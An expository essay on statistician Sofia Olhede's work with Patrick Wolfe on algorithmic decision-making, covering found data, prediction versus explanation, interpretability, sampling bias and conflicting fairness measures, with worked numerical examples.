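# Sofia Olhede on statistics and algorithmic decision-making

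## Who Sofia Olhede is and how Olhede sees statistics, data science and machine learning

Sofia Charlotta Olhede (born 1977) is a British-Swedish mathematical statistician and professor of statistics at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. She studies time series (measurements taken in sequence), networks, and high-dimensional data, in which each person or object has very many measurements. She received her doctorate from Imperial College London in 2003, taught there until 2007, then moved to University College London and in 2019 to EPFL. Her EPFL staff profile, *Sofia Charlotta Olhede*, also lists a 2018 fellowship of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, awarded partly for work on networks and for "advancing research in data science". Olhede has also written and spoken about how to judge algorithms that make decisions about people, and who should be responsible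 for them. Most of this writing dates from 2017 to 2019, and most of it is joint work with Patrick Wolfe, a statistician who held posts at University College London and at Purdue University in the United States. They do not say which of them contributed which argument.

Three terms recur in it. Olhede and Wolfe (2018), in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, define an algorithm as a set of instructions to follow exactly, and their example is a recipe in a cookbook. Some algorithms take the same steps every time, as in sorting a list of numbers; others involve chance, as in shuffling cards. A statistical model is a mathematical description of how observations arise, including the part that varies at random. A very simple model of house prices would be

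price = a + b × floor area + random variation,

where a and b are numbers that an analyst estimates from past sales. The procedure that computes a and b, and then turns a new floor area into a predicted price, is an algorithm. An automated decision is a decision about a person that an algorithm makes without necessary human intervention. Suppose a bank's software predicts each applicant's chance of default and refuses everyone above 10 per cent. The refusal is an automated decision, and the 10 per cent comes from the bank, since no model of repayment can supply it.

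### The public record

Olhede came to these questions partly through building institutions. According to EPFL's *MATH 342* course page, she was on the team that set up the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. In 2016 she and Andrew Blake reported on the workshops the institute held in its first year to explore what data science research could be. Her biography for AMLD, an applied machine learning conference held at EPFL, also lists her as a member of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning and of a data governance group run by the Royal Society and the British Academy.

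In 2017 Olhede and Wolfe asked in *Significance*, the magazine of the Royal Statistical Society, who is liable when an algorithm goes wrong. They held a discussion meeting at the Royal Society in London on 30 and 31 October of that year with the linguist Tony McEnery and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. The data scientist Bobby Stuijfzand reported in the Jean Golding Institute's *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society* that the first day covered law and regulation. Much of the discussion was about systems so complex that nobody can work out how they reached a decision. If a self-driving car kills someone and no one can say why it drove as it did, a court will struggle to assign liability. The second day began with benefits, such as the United Nations' use of satellite images to find settlements in disaster areas, then moved to health data and how easily analysts can re-identify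 people in supposedly anonymous records.

Twelve papers from the meeting appeared in August 2018, with *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* as their introduction. In it, Olhede and Wolfe complain that public debate swings between unrealistic hopes and exaggerated fears, and that existential worries, such as autonomous weapons going out of control, draw attention away from the more immediate problems of privacy and bias. Much of the introduction surveys the other contributors' arguments, so readers need to check whose view a passage states.

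In June 2018 the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, launched a commission on algorithms in the justice system. According to Legal Futures' *Ethical risks of using algorithms in justice system under spotlight*, its three commissioners were Olhede, the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the Law Society's vice-president Christina Blacklaws, and its subjects included a tool Durham Constabulary used to assess the risk of reoffending. The commission drew on four public evidence sessions, 75 expert contributors and around 80 written submissions, according to the Law Society's *Algorithm use in the criminal justice system report* page. Michael Veale was lead author of the resulting report, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (2019), but its conclusions are those of the whole commission. On 1 November 2018 Olhede also spoke in London at an event on social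 science methods and automated algorithms; the organisers released the recording as *Data governance and the ethics of algorithmic decision-making* (2019).

In January 2020, Olhede had a twenty-minute slot in AMLD's AI and policy track for a talk called "Data, algorithms and data governance". No later substantive statement by her on algorithmic decisions has been found, and the current research interests EPFL lists for her are mathematical.

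### Four implications for statistics

Olhede gives her fullest account of what all this means for her discipline in *The future of statistics and data science* (Olhede and Wolfe, 2018), a short essay for a special journal issue on the role of statistics in the era of big data. Olhede and Wolfe draw four implications from three changes: sensors are everywhere, storage is cheap, and anyone can buy computing power.

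The first is that many modern data sets record human behaviour, or at least contain information that someone could trace to particular people. Mathematical statisticians have mostly left such matters to others, and Olhede and Wolfe admit that many have had little training in the rules on data from human subjects. They do not think statisticians can keep leaving these matters to others, because the rules determine what data they may collect, keep and analyse, and therefore which methods are worth inventing.

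Second, Olhede and Wolfe expect regulation to cover what people may do with data as well as how they keep it private. Their reason is partly geometrical, in that removing names, however carefully, gives only limited privacy when a data set holds many measurements on each family. For example, twenty-six yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different sets of answers, roughly one for every resident of the United Kingdom. Real answers do not spread out so evenly, but real data sets often hold hundreds of items per person. If secrecy cannot fully protect people, rules on how data is used have to provide some of the protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, already has rules on automated decisions as well as on storage. *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019), a report to the US National Science Foundation,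 describes two consequences for analysts. People may withdraw from a study at any time, which can force heavy recomputation, and an analyst whose system refuses a loan must be able to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as two more years of steady employment.

Third, the kinds of data have changed. Where a statistician once had a single number per observation, there may now be an image, a text, a sound or a three-dimensional shape, and sometimes several of these for one event. Olhede and Wolfe give the example of a brain scan taken while electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity, so that two instruments produce quite different data about the same brain. Carmichael and Marron (2018) similarly suggest in *Data Science vs. Statistics* that complexity may be a bigger challenge than volume, and point out that in such work it is often unclear what the basic unit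 of analysis should be.

The fourth implication has the most direct bearing on algorithms that judge people. Classical theory very often assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed. Take a health service that wants the average blood pressure of adults in a city. It draws names at random from a complete register and measures each person once. The readings are identically distributed, because every draw comes from the same population with the same chances, and they are independent, because one person's reading gives no information about the next. Now suppose the service instead uses readings that owners of home monitors have uploaded. Some people upload daily and others once, and different makes of monitor err in different ways, so the readings no longer come from a single source with a single pattern of variation. Nor are they independent, since two readings from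 one person, or from one faulty batch of monitors, tend to err together. Olhede and Wolfe call such observations "found": somebody gathered them incidentally or for another purpose. (Monitor owners may also differ from the rest of the city, which is a question of bias.)

What this costs is easy to underestimate. Write σ for the spread (standard deviation) of single readings, n for their number and ρ for the correlation between any two of them. Then

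variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the readings are independent, ρ is zero and the uncertainty shrinks as n grows. If σ is 15 units and n is 10,000, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and the truth, is 0.15. If all the monitors share an unknown calibration error that raises ρ to 0.01, the standard error rises to about 1.5, and the 10,000 readings carry as much information about the average as 99 independent ones. Collecting a million more would hardly help, since every new reading would contain the same calibration error. An analyst who used the ordinary formula would still report a standard error of 0.15, about a tenth of the correct value.

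Reid (2018) writes in *Statistical science in the world of big data*, an essay in the same special issue, that independence is an especially unreliable assumption in very large data sets. Carmichael and Marron give an example of the other failure. Cancer researchers pool measurements from many laboratories to get enough patients, and each laboratory's data has its own biases despite careful protocols.

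None of this was new to statisticians in 2018. Time-series analysis, Olhede's own field, exists because successive measurements depend on each other, and Reid recalls the 1936 magazine poll that failed spectacularly despite some 2.4 million responses. Olhede and Wolfe can fairly claim that such data used to be the exception and are now the usual case, and that people now routinely base decisions on them.

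They end by warning that statistics will either meet these challenges or "risk rapidly becoming irrelevant to the future of data science and artificial intelligence". That May they returned to the profession's prospects in *The AI Spring of 2018*, a two-page column in *Significance* on what the race between nations for dominance in artificial intelligence implies for statistics and statisticians. He and colleagues describe the choice in nearly the same words, as one between leading data science and declining into irrelevance. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Wolfe took part in the workshop behind their report, the organisers deliberately included provocative statements, and the report's intended readers included university administrators and funding agencies. As evidence, He and colleagues cite a shortage of statisticians in leadership positions and a curriculum that has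 stagnated relative to newer fields. Statistics graduates were finding jobs easily, which would seem to be evidence against decline, but He and colleagues attribute this to employers' desperation for data scientists. Reid is calmer. She grants that it is easy to feel that statistics is missing the wave, but holds that its classical concepts are more relevant than ever.

Both could be right, because a university could close its statistics department and still teach sampling and uncertainty in its computer science department. The warning is much more plausible as a forecast about the statistics profession than about its ideas.

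### Is data science a separate field?

The warning presupposes that data science differs from statistics, which statisticians dispute. Olhede and Wolfe call it "a blend of statistics, computer science and mathematics". Two simpler, competing views are that data science is statistics under a fashionable name, and that it is a field of its own, defined by the tasks it gets done.

The first rival view equates data science with statistics, sometimes as a joke ("data science is statistics on a Mac") and sometimes seriously. Bin Yu argued in 2014, as president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, that statisticians should own data science because it is what they do. Carmichael and Marron's history helps her case, since it traces the idea to statisticians, beginning with John Tukey in 1962, and finds the idea and the name together in a statistician's work by 1998. Reid disagrees with Yu,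 and takes her objection from the statistician Jenny Bryan, who says that people who equate the two fields cannot also say that "data wrangling", the work of cleaning and reshaping raw data, is not statistics. The objection does not refute the equation in principle, but it shows that statisticians who accept the equation would have to teach, publish and reward a good deal of work that many of them have regarded as beneath the subject.

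The best evidence for the second rival is a difference of purpose. In Carmichael and Marron's caricature, the computer scientist wants a system that accomplishes some task and the statistician wants to learn how the world works, so each finds the other's methods pointless. Carmichael and Marron decline to treat this difference as a border between disciplines. They draw on John Chambers's 1993 distinction between "lesser" statistics, the methods found in textbooks and journals, and "greater" statistics, which is everything to do with learning from data. Data science is a different discipline if statistics means the lesser kind, but not if it means the greater kind. That settles the verbal part of the dispute but leaves open which kind university departments will practise, which is what worries Olhede and Wolfe.

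Machine learning is hard to separate sharply from statistics. He and colleagues say that by the 1990s its methods and principles had proved closely related, if not identical, to those of statistics, and that the algorithms behind recent successes in vision and speech had changed little since the 1980s. Olhede and Wolfe similarly say that neural networks became competitive once computers were fast enough and, crucially, there was enough data. On this account, machine learning largely shares its methods with statistics and differs mainly in its aims, since its practitioners usually care more about predicting well than about explaining. He and colleagues add that machine learning also aims to imitate human intelligence, an aim statisticians do not share.

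So the blend is the most defensible of the three descriptions, though its support comes from a small circle. Reid, who also favours a multidisciplinary definition, thanks both Olhede and Yu for conversations that shaped her essay, and Carmichael and Marron concede that computer scientists might map the fields differently. Olhede and Wolfe's list of ingredients also omits the subjects to which people apply the methods. Reid includes these subjects, and He and colleagues name "domain fields" beside statistics and computer science, where Olhede and Wolfe name mathematics instead. Yet two of Olhede and Wolfe's own four implications, on human behaviour and on regulation, are about this kind of outside knowledge, which is needed to decide whether a lender may use a family's records and what happens when the family wants them back.

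## Prediction without explanation

Whether a lender or an employer should rely on personal records depends partly on what its algorithm does with them. Olhede and Wolfe sort algorithms by their builders' aims. In the explanatory framework, an analyst starts from an explicit and fairly simple statistical model. In the predictive framework, the analyst does not specify how the data arose and tries only to keep the error on future observations low. The distinction goes back to Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, who described two "cultures" of data analysis in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the one that starts from an explicit model.

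A few invented house sales show the difference. Five flats of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 square metres sell for 185, 210, 260, 310 and 335 thousand pounds. Fitted to these sales, the earlier model of house prices becomes

price = 20 + 4 × floor area + random variation,

and the random part typically amounts to about 9 thousand pounds. From this an analyst learns that each extra square metre goes with about £4,000 on the price. A second analyst writes down no such formula and prices a flat by averaging the two sold flats closest to it in size. Then two more flats sell, one of 55 square metres for 236 thousand and one of 75 for 323 thousand. The line predicted 240 and 320, so it missed by 4 and 3. The averaging rule predicted 235 and 322.5, so it missed by 1 and 0.5. By the predictive standard the averaging rule is better (a real test would need far more than two sales), and it does not matter that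 it contains no price per square metre.

The averaging rule is also easy to follow, so an algorithm built only to predict need not be opaque. Such algorithms usually become opaque when their builders, trying to reduce error, combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can trace.

### What a low error leaves out

Olhede and Wolfe start from the fact that a low error does not show why a prediction comes out as it does. Some relationship between the variables produces the good predictions, but if nobody wrote it down, nobody has examined it. It may be spurious, or society may not want employers or lenders to use it. Even a genuine and permitted relationship may fail once somebody acts on it, because changing one variable does not necessarily change another that has varied with it.

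Their example is an algorithm that makes hiring decisions from CVs and uses the font as one of its inputs. The font might help predict the outcome, but most people would feel that it should not affect a hiring decision, and it might correlate with gender or ethnicity. Suppose an employer builds the algorithm from the records of 500 women and 500 men, and that its managers ignored fonts and hired 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. If 300 of the women and 100 of the men used a serif font, the managers hired 90 of the 400 serif users (22.5 per cent) and 160 of the other 600 (about 26.7 per cent). An algorithm with no access to applicants' sex can therefore lower its error by giving serif users lower scores.

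Testing on new applicants would not reveal that the font is a stand-in for sex. Such a test does catch coincidences, because a font that predicted hiring by luck in the first thousand CVs would stop predicting it in the next thousand. But if the font is standing in for sex, it will keep predicting hiring for as long as managers and applicants behave as before. The same woman can raise her predicted chance of being hired from 22.5 to 26.7 per cent by switching to a sans-serif font.

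The warning about cause and effect applies to the explanatory framework too. The £4,000 per square metre is also an association, and an owner who builds an extension may not get that much for it, since large flats may be more common in expensive districts. Breiman recalls a study of university salaries that fitted a linear model with sex and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for sex was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the analysts had concentrated on the model and had not asked whether they could answer the question with their data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, remembers that he first thought Breiman was distinguishing models that describe data from causal models, which describe the process that generates the data. This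 distinction, rather than the one between simple models and flexible predictors, matters to anyone planning to intervene.

Olhede and Wolfe therefore move between two meanings of "explanation". One is an account of how the algorithm reached its output, and the other is an account of why people or prices behave as they do. The first is enough in the font example, because anyone who could see the algorithm deducting points for serif fonts would know enough to object, even without knowing why the managers preferred men. An employer who wants to know whether a training course would improve its staff needs the second, which a simple formula fitted to past records will not necessarily supply.

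Olhede and Wolfe note that in a large population some people will have combinations of characteristics that nobody else has, and that very little can guarantee the quality of a prediction about them, especially one from a complex model. They suggest that fair treatment might then mean offering such a person the options open to the most similar part of the general population. This requires a measure of similarity, and people can disagree about which to use. For example, an engineer returning after ten years away might be most similar to new graduates or to senior staff.

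### Breiman's case for prediction

Olhede and Wolfe concede much of the case for prediction without explanation. Prediction has succeeded in web search and product recommendation, and neural networks have succeeded in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. More complex techniques often perform better. Olhede and Wolfe also doubt the usual argument for simplicity, because scientists who looked for simple laws were bound to find mostly simple laws. Some true relationships, such as those governing the weather, may be too complex for anyone to have discovered from scarce data. It is also not obvious why anyone should prefer a simple explanation that cannot predict anything.

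Breiman makes this last point much more forcefully. When an analyst fits a simple model, the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. The standard checks are poor at detecting this. Breiman simulated data with seven variables and a controlled departure from linearity, and the usual tests did not reject the linear model until the departure was extreme. The data usually don't single out one model either. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1 per cent of the best but imply that different variables matter.

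His main example compares logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, with his own random forest. A forest consists of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions that leads to a prediction. The computer grows each tree on a random resample of the cases, picks at random which variables each question may use, and takes the majority vote of the trees. The data covered 19 variables for each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression reduced it to 17.4 per cent and the forest to 12.3 per cent.

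The regression weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 per cent, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent. The regression was easy to interpret, but it was wrong about which variables mattered. Breiman concludes that the goal of analysis is "not interpretability, but accurate information".

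This is a serious objection to treating a simple model as an explanation just because people can understand it, but it does not show that accurate models provide explanations. To rank the variables, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among patients and measured how much the error rose. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, advise against this method because shuffling creates combinations that never occur in reality and tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated. Breiman's finding still holds because he also tried each variable alone, but an analyst who relied on the shuffling could easily go wrong.

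Mentch and Hooker also report that adding columns of pure noise can make a forest markedly more accurate, particularly when the real signal is weak. A valid statistical test will then correctly show that the noise improves the predictions. So a variable can improve accuracy even if it is unrelated to the outcome, which supports the first step of Olhede and Wolfe's argument more strongly than the font example does.

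Mentch and Hooker want to keep using flexible methods. They used 25,727 observations from six wildlife refuges to study whether temperature mattered to when tree swallows migrate, apart from the time of year. They replaced each day's maximum temperature with its difference from the average for that date and place, then compared forests built on the real differences with forests built on shuffled ones. They found strong evidence of an effect at four of the refuges. The researchers had to choose the question and design the comparison themselves, even though the forest modeled the complicated background.

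### Does accuracy require complexity?

Breiman held that simplicity and accuracy generally conflict. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F and A+. A parole study that Olhede and Wolfe have shown in a slide presentation gives some reason for doubt. Sheldon Zhang, Robert Roberts and David Farabee (2014) followed 91,334 parolees for up to two years to examine COMPAS, a risk and needs assessment that California's prison department had adopted for parole planning. COMPAS had an "area under the curve" of 0.70 for rearrest on any charge, and did worse for violent offences. The 0.70 means that if one rearrested parolee and one who was not rearrested are picked at random, the rearrested parolee has the higher risk score about seven times in ten. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

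A model using four facts from official records (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed just as well as COMPAS. The extra information in COMPAS apparently did not make it more accurate, though the study did not test whether a more flexible algorithm could have made better predictions from the same records. Two scores with the same area under the curve may still rank different people as dangerous, and one may be less fair than the other. Measures of fairness can themselves conflict. The short model has one clear advantage over the CV algorithm because anyone can see that it uses gender and argue about whether it should.

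Recent comparisons suggest that the performance gap between simple and opaque models varies a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) includes results for both kinds of model on seven data sets, scored from 0 to 1 by how well a model identifies the members of each class. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.815. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, but a single decision tree scored 0.844, so much of the gap came from choosing the wrong simple model. When the better of these two simple models is used for each data set, the best opaque model is ahead by less than 0.05 on five data sets, by about 0.1 on the sixth and by 0.19 on the seventh.

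*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets and found no stable ranking among them for classification, the task of sorting cases into types. An organisation therefore cannot know in advance which simple model to try, or how much accuracy it would lose. It can find out by testing several, and until it does, it has no grounds for saying that its problem requires an opaque model.

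### Explaining an opaque model

In 2018 Olhede and Wolfe called it an open question whether the predictive framework could produce an explanation. Researchers have since tried to build accurate models that people can inspect and to explain opaque ones after the fact.

The first approach has made progress on data that fits in a table. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a modified neural network in which every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights that anyone can look up. On 55 data sets, its accuracy was within 0.2 per cent of the opaque original's. A rejected applicant could learn which earlier applicants most affected the prediction. But the network still determines which cases are alike, so the applicant might see a list of people who had used the same font and never discover that they had this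 in common.

Explanations after the fact are less secure. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to predict those people's emotions, because they had tested many places without correcting for chance. Many methods for explaining neural networks similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Comparing each result with the result from a randomised network removes some of these errors, but not the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, much as Breiman's competing equations could fit the same data.

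Researchers disagree about how far the study of networks' internal workings can go. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons, the individual computing units, are understandable as they stand, and that researchers had misread the evidence that they were hopelessly tangled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons can be concisely described and predicted, but this is hardly independent support, since Cammarata is a co-author. Describing neurons also falls short of explaining a particular decision. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the team has turned to safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Nanda,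 Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already described a similar retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a network's internal activity into text, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which one language model describes the activity in text and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanation. The descriptions can still reveal traits of a user that the network could infer from context, including gender.

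An employer whose language model reads CVs might discover with such a tool that the model had inferred applicants' sex. The employer would still not know whether the inference affected the scores, since a network can encode information that it does not use. To find out, the employer could run an experiment by submitting the same CV in two fonts, or under a man's and a woman's name, and comparing the results.

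## Biased samples and unfair decisions

Submitting two versions of a CV shows how an algorithm treats a font or a name, but not whether the records used to build the algorithm give a fair picture of applicants. Olhede and Wolfe argue that having more records does not in general solve this problem, though people often assume it does. This is because the data may cover a skewed selection of people or events, which is sampling bias, or may accurately record an unequal society.

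### Selective recording

Their example of a biased sample is a city whose residents report damaged streets by mobile phone. The reports follow the density of phones rather than of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts have 1,000 potholes each. Residents report 80 per cent of them in the first district, where most people have smartphones, and 20 per cent in the second. If the council assigns repair crews in proportion to reports, the first district gets four times as many crews for the same amount of damage.

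After a hard winter there are ten times as many potholes, and the council gets 8,000 reports from the first district and 2,000 from the second. The first district's share of the reports is still 80 per cent, while its true share of the potholes is 50 per cent. By the ordinary formula, the standard error has fallen from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.4, so the estimate appears more precise but is no more accurate.

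The council can correct for this by reweighting, or dividing each district's reports by its reporting rate. Then 800/0.8 and 200/0.2 both give 1,000. But this works only if the council knows the rates. If it thinks the second district reports 40 per cent of its potholes, it will estimate 500. Reweighting also fails for a third district where nobody has the app, because that district will send no reports however many potholes it has. To learn the rates and interpret its large found sample, the council would need a small planned one. It could send inspectors to randomly selected streets and check what share of the potholes they find are already in its records.

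In the slide presentation that includes the parole study, Olhede and Wolfe question the idea that an analyst with all the data no longer needs to think about sampling. Their counterexamples are a street-repair app and the Twitter messages about Hurricane Sandy. A council that has every report made through the app still has no data on the potholes that nobody reported.

Olhede and Wolfe argue from examples. The mathematical support comes from the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, shows that for any data set, random or not,

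sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that is in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between that quantity and being in the data. If people with high values are more likely to be recorded, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about probability, provided the recorded values are correct.

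Each pothole counts as 1 if it is in the first district and 0 if it is in the second. The average is 0.5 among all potholes and 0.8 among reported ones. Half of all potholes are reported, so the middle term is 1. Since σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.6, the error is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. The hard winter changes none of the three terms, so the error stays the same.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well. Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation causes a large error when the population is large. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump in a survey about the 2016 US presidential election. With 2.3 million responses, about 1 per cent of eligible voters, the error would be roughly 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage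 points. A simple random sample of about 400 people would typically be as accurate.

The formula also shows why Olhede and Wolfe need the words "in general". When f is 1 the error is zero, so data on everyone has no sampling bias. Data on nearly everyone can be less accurate than its coverage suggests. If f is 0.8 and ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.025σ, which is the typical error of a random sample of 1,600, whatever the size of the population.

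Analysts can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true average already. They could for Covid-19 vaccination in the United States, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. The Delphi–Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 they overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points. Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) gives the Facebook survey's estimate as 70 per cent, against the CDC's 53. The Axios–Ipsos survey, with only about 1,000 responses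 each time, was off by about 4 points in mid-May, and its margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses carried less information than 10 responses from a simple random sample. The CDC's counts may be wrong too, but even if they were off by 5 per cent, the Facebook survey would still be 14 to 20 points too high. Its organisers had warned that they designed it to compare times and places, not to estimate levels. That is only a partial defence, because the error grew from a few points in January, so the survey got the trend wrong as well. Its ranking of the states also agreed poorly with the CDC's in March, though much better in May.

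The surveys also show the limits of reweighting. The small survey drew on a panel recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, and its organisers gave tablets and internet access to members who had neither. Household Pulse could contact only about 81 per cent of households, those for which the bureau had a phone number or email address. The others had no chance of being included, like the potholes in the district without the app. The bureau reweighted the responses by race and education, among other things, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

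All this evidence is about averages, and Meng regards predictions about individuals as harder. Extra data can help an algorithm that scores individuals in a way that it could not help the council. If a lender has records of 9,900 men and 100 women, ten times as many records would include 1,000 women. That might be enough to learn how women's repayments depend on income, even though women would still be 1 per cent of the data. The extra records would not help if the lender had only ever accepted women with unusually secure jobs, because the women added would also have such jobs.

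### Accurate records of an unequal society

Olhede and Wolfe's other source of bias remains even when nobody is missing from the data. Their example is arrest rates that differ by race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people sell drugs in each of two neighbourhoods of equal size. The police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 30 of its sellers, compared with 10 in the second. The list of 40 arrests contains no mistakes. A model built from it will correctly predict that residents of the first neighbourhood are three times as likely to be arrested, but a court that takes this to mean they are three times as likely to offend will be wrong. If the police then send more patrols wherever the model predicts arrests, next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction.

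The arrests are another selective sample of offending, with recording rates of 30 and 10 per cent. Reweighting would correct them if anyone knew those rates. The police cannot count the drug sales they failed to detect the way inspectors can count potholes by walking down a street.

The right response is harder to determine when the difference is real. Members of one group might repay loans less often because past discrimination left them with lower pay and smaller savings. Even a perfect record of repayments would show this difference, and better sampling would not remove it. People would still disagree about what a lender may do with an accurate prediction. Olhede and Wolfe call for very careful analysis whenever rates differ between groups, but they do not separate this case from the one in which the records mismeasure behaviour. The two cases need different remedies, since better measurement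 helps only with the second.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

What a lender or a court may do depends partly on how fairness is defined, and Olhede and Wolfe report several definitions that others have proposed. One is that similar people should be treated similarly. This requires an agreed measure of similarity, which is as hard to find here as in the case of the engineer returning to work.

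A second definition is counterfactual. The tester asks whether the decision would change if the same person had a different sex or race. In a simple version of this test, the tester puts a woman's name and then a man's on the same CV. The algorithm that scores applicants by font would pass, because changing the name does not change the font. To catch the problem, the tester would have to change everything about the CV that the applicant's sex had influenced, and so would need to know that sex influences the choice of font. Olhede and Wolfe accept that even with causal methods, the data may not contain the information needed to make a decision fair.

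A third definition compares groups, and here the difficulty is mathematical. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. One was COMPAS, the tool in the California parole study, which journalists at ProPublica had called biased against black people the year before. For any tool that labels people high or low risk,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

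The symbols are all proportions within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk.

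The formula follows from counting people. Suppose groups A and B both have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, but the base rate is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend but labelled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| FNR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/200 = 30% |
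| FPR | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the high-risk label is never wrong.

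Suppose a court requires a false positive rate of 7.5 per cent in both groups. If the label must also stay 70 per cent reliable in both, the tool will miss 82.5 per cent of the reoffenders in group A. If the tool must still miss only 30 per cent of them, the label has to be about 90 per cent reliable in group A and 70 per cent in group B, which would require a better tool for group A than the court has.

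Olhede and Wolfe write that group fairness often fails, citing Chouldechova's paper. More precisely, a tool can satisfy some group measures only by failing others. This conflict is arithmetical, so no better algorithm will remove it unless its high-risk labels are never wrong. Statisticians can calculate the harm each choice does and who suffers it, but they cannot derive the right choice from the formula. If a high-risk label keeps people in prison, there is a strong case for equalising the false positive rate across groups, since false positives are the people who lose their liberty for nothing. If the label brings an offer of housing or drug treatment, missing somebody who needed help may matter more.

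The formula also shows that unequal false positive rates can follow from the base rates alone, so they do not prove that anybody built the tool carelessly. But this defence depends on the base rates being accurate. If 0.5 and 0.2 are rates of rearrest, and the police watch group A more closely, then p, PPV and both error rates all describe arrests rather than offences. A tool could satisfy whichever measure the court chose and still be unfair because the records are biased.

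### Using protected attributes to correct bias

These group comparisons all require knowing who belongs to which group. Olhede and Wolfe warn that deleting protected attributes such as sex and race from the data to prevent discrimination can defeat that purpose. If the remaining data is correlated with the deleted attributes, there may be no algorithm that can ensure fairness.

In the earlier hiring example, the algorithm gave lower scores to serif users, most of whom were women, so women scored 24.2 per cent on average and men 25.8. An employer that has recorded applicants' sex can calculate this gap, trace it to the font and remove the font from the model. Without that record, the employer can see only that serif users score lower. It might guess why if the model has one variable, but is unlikely to work it out if there are several hundred.

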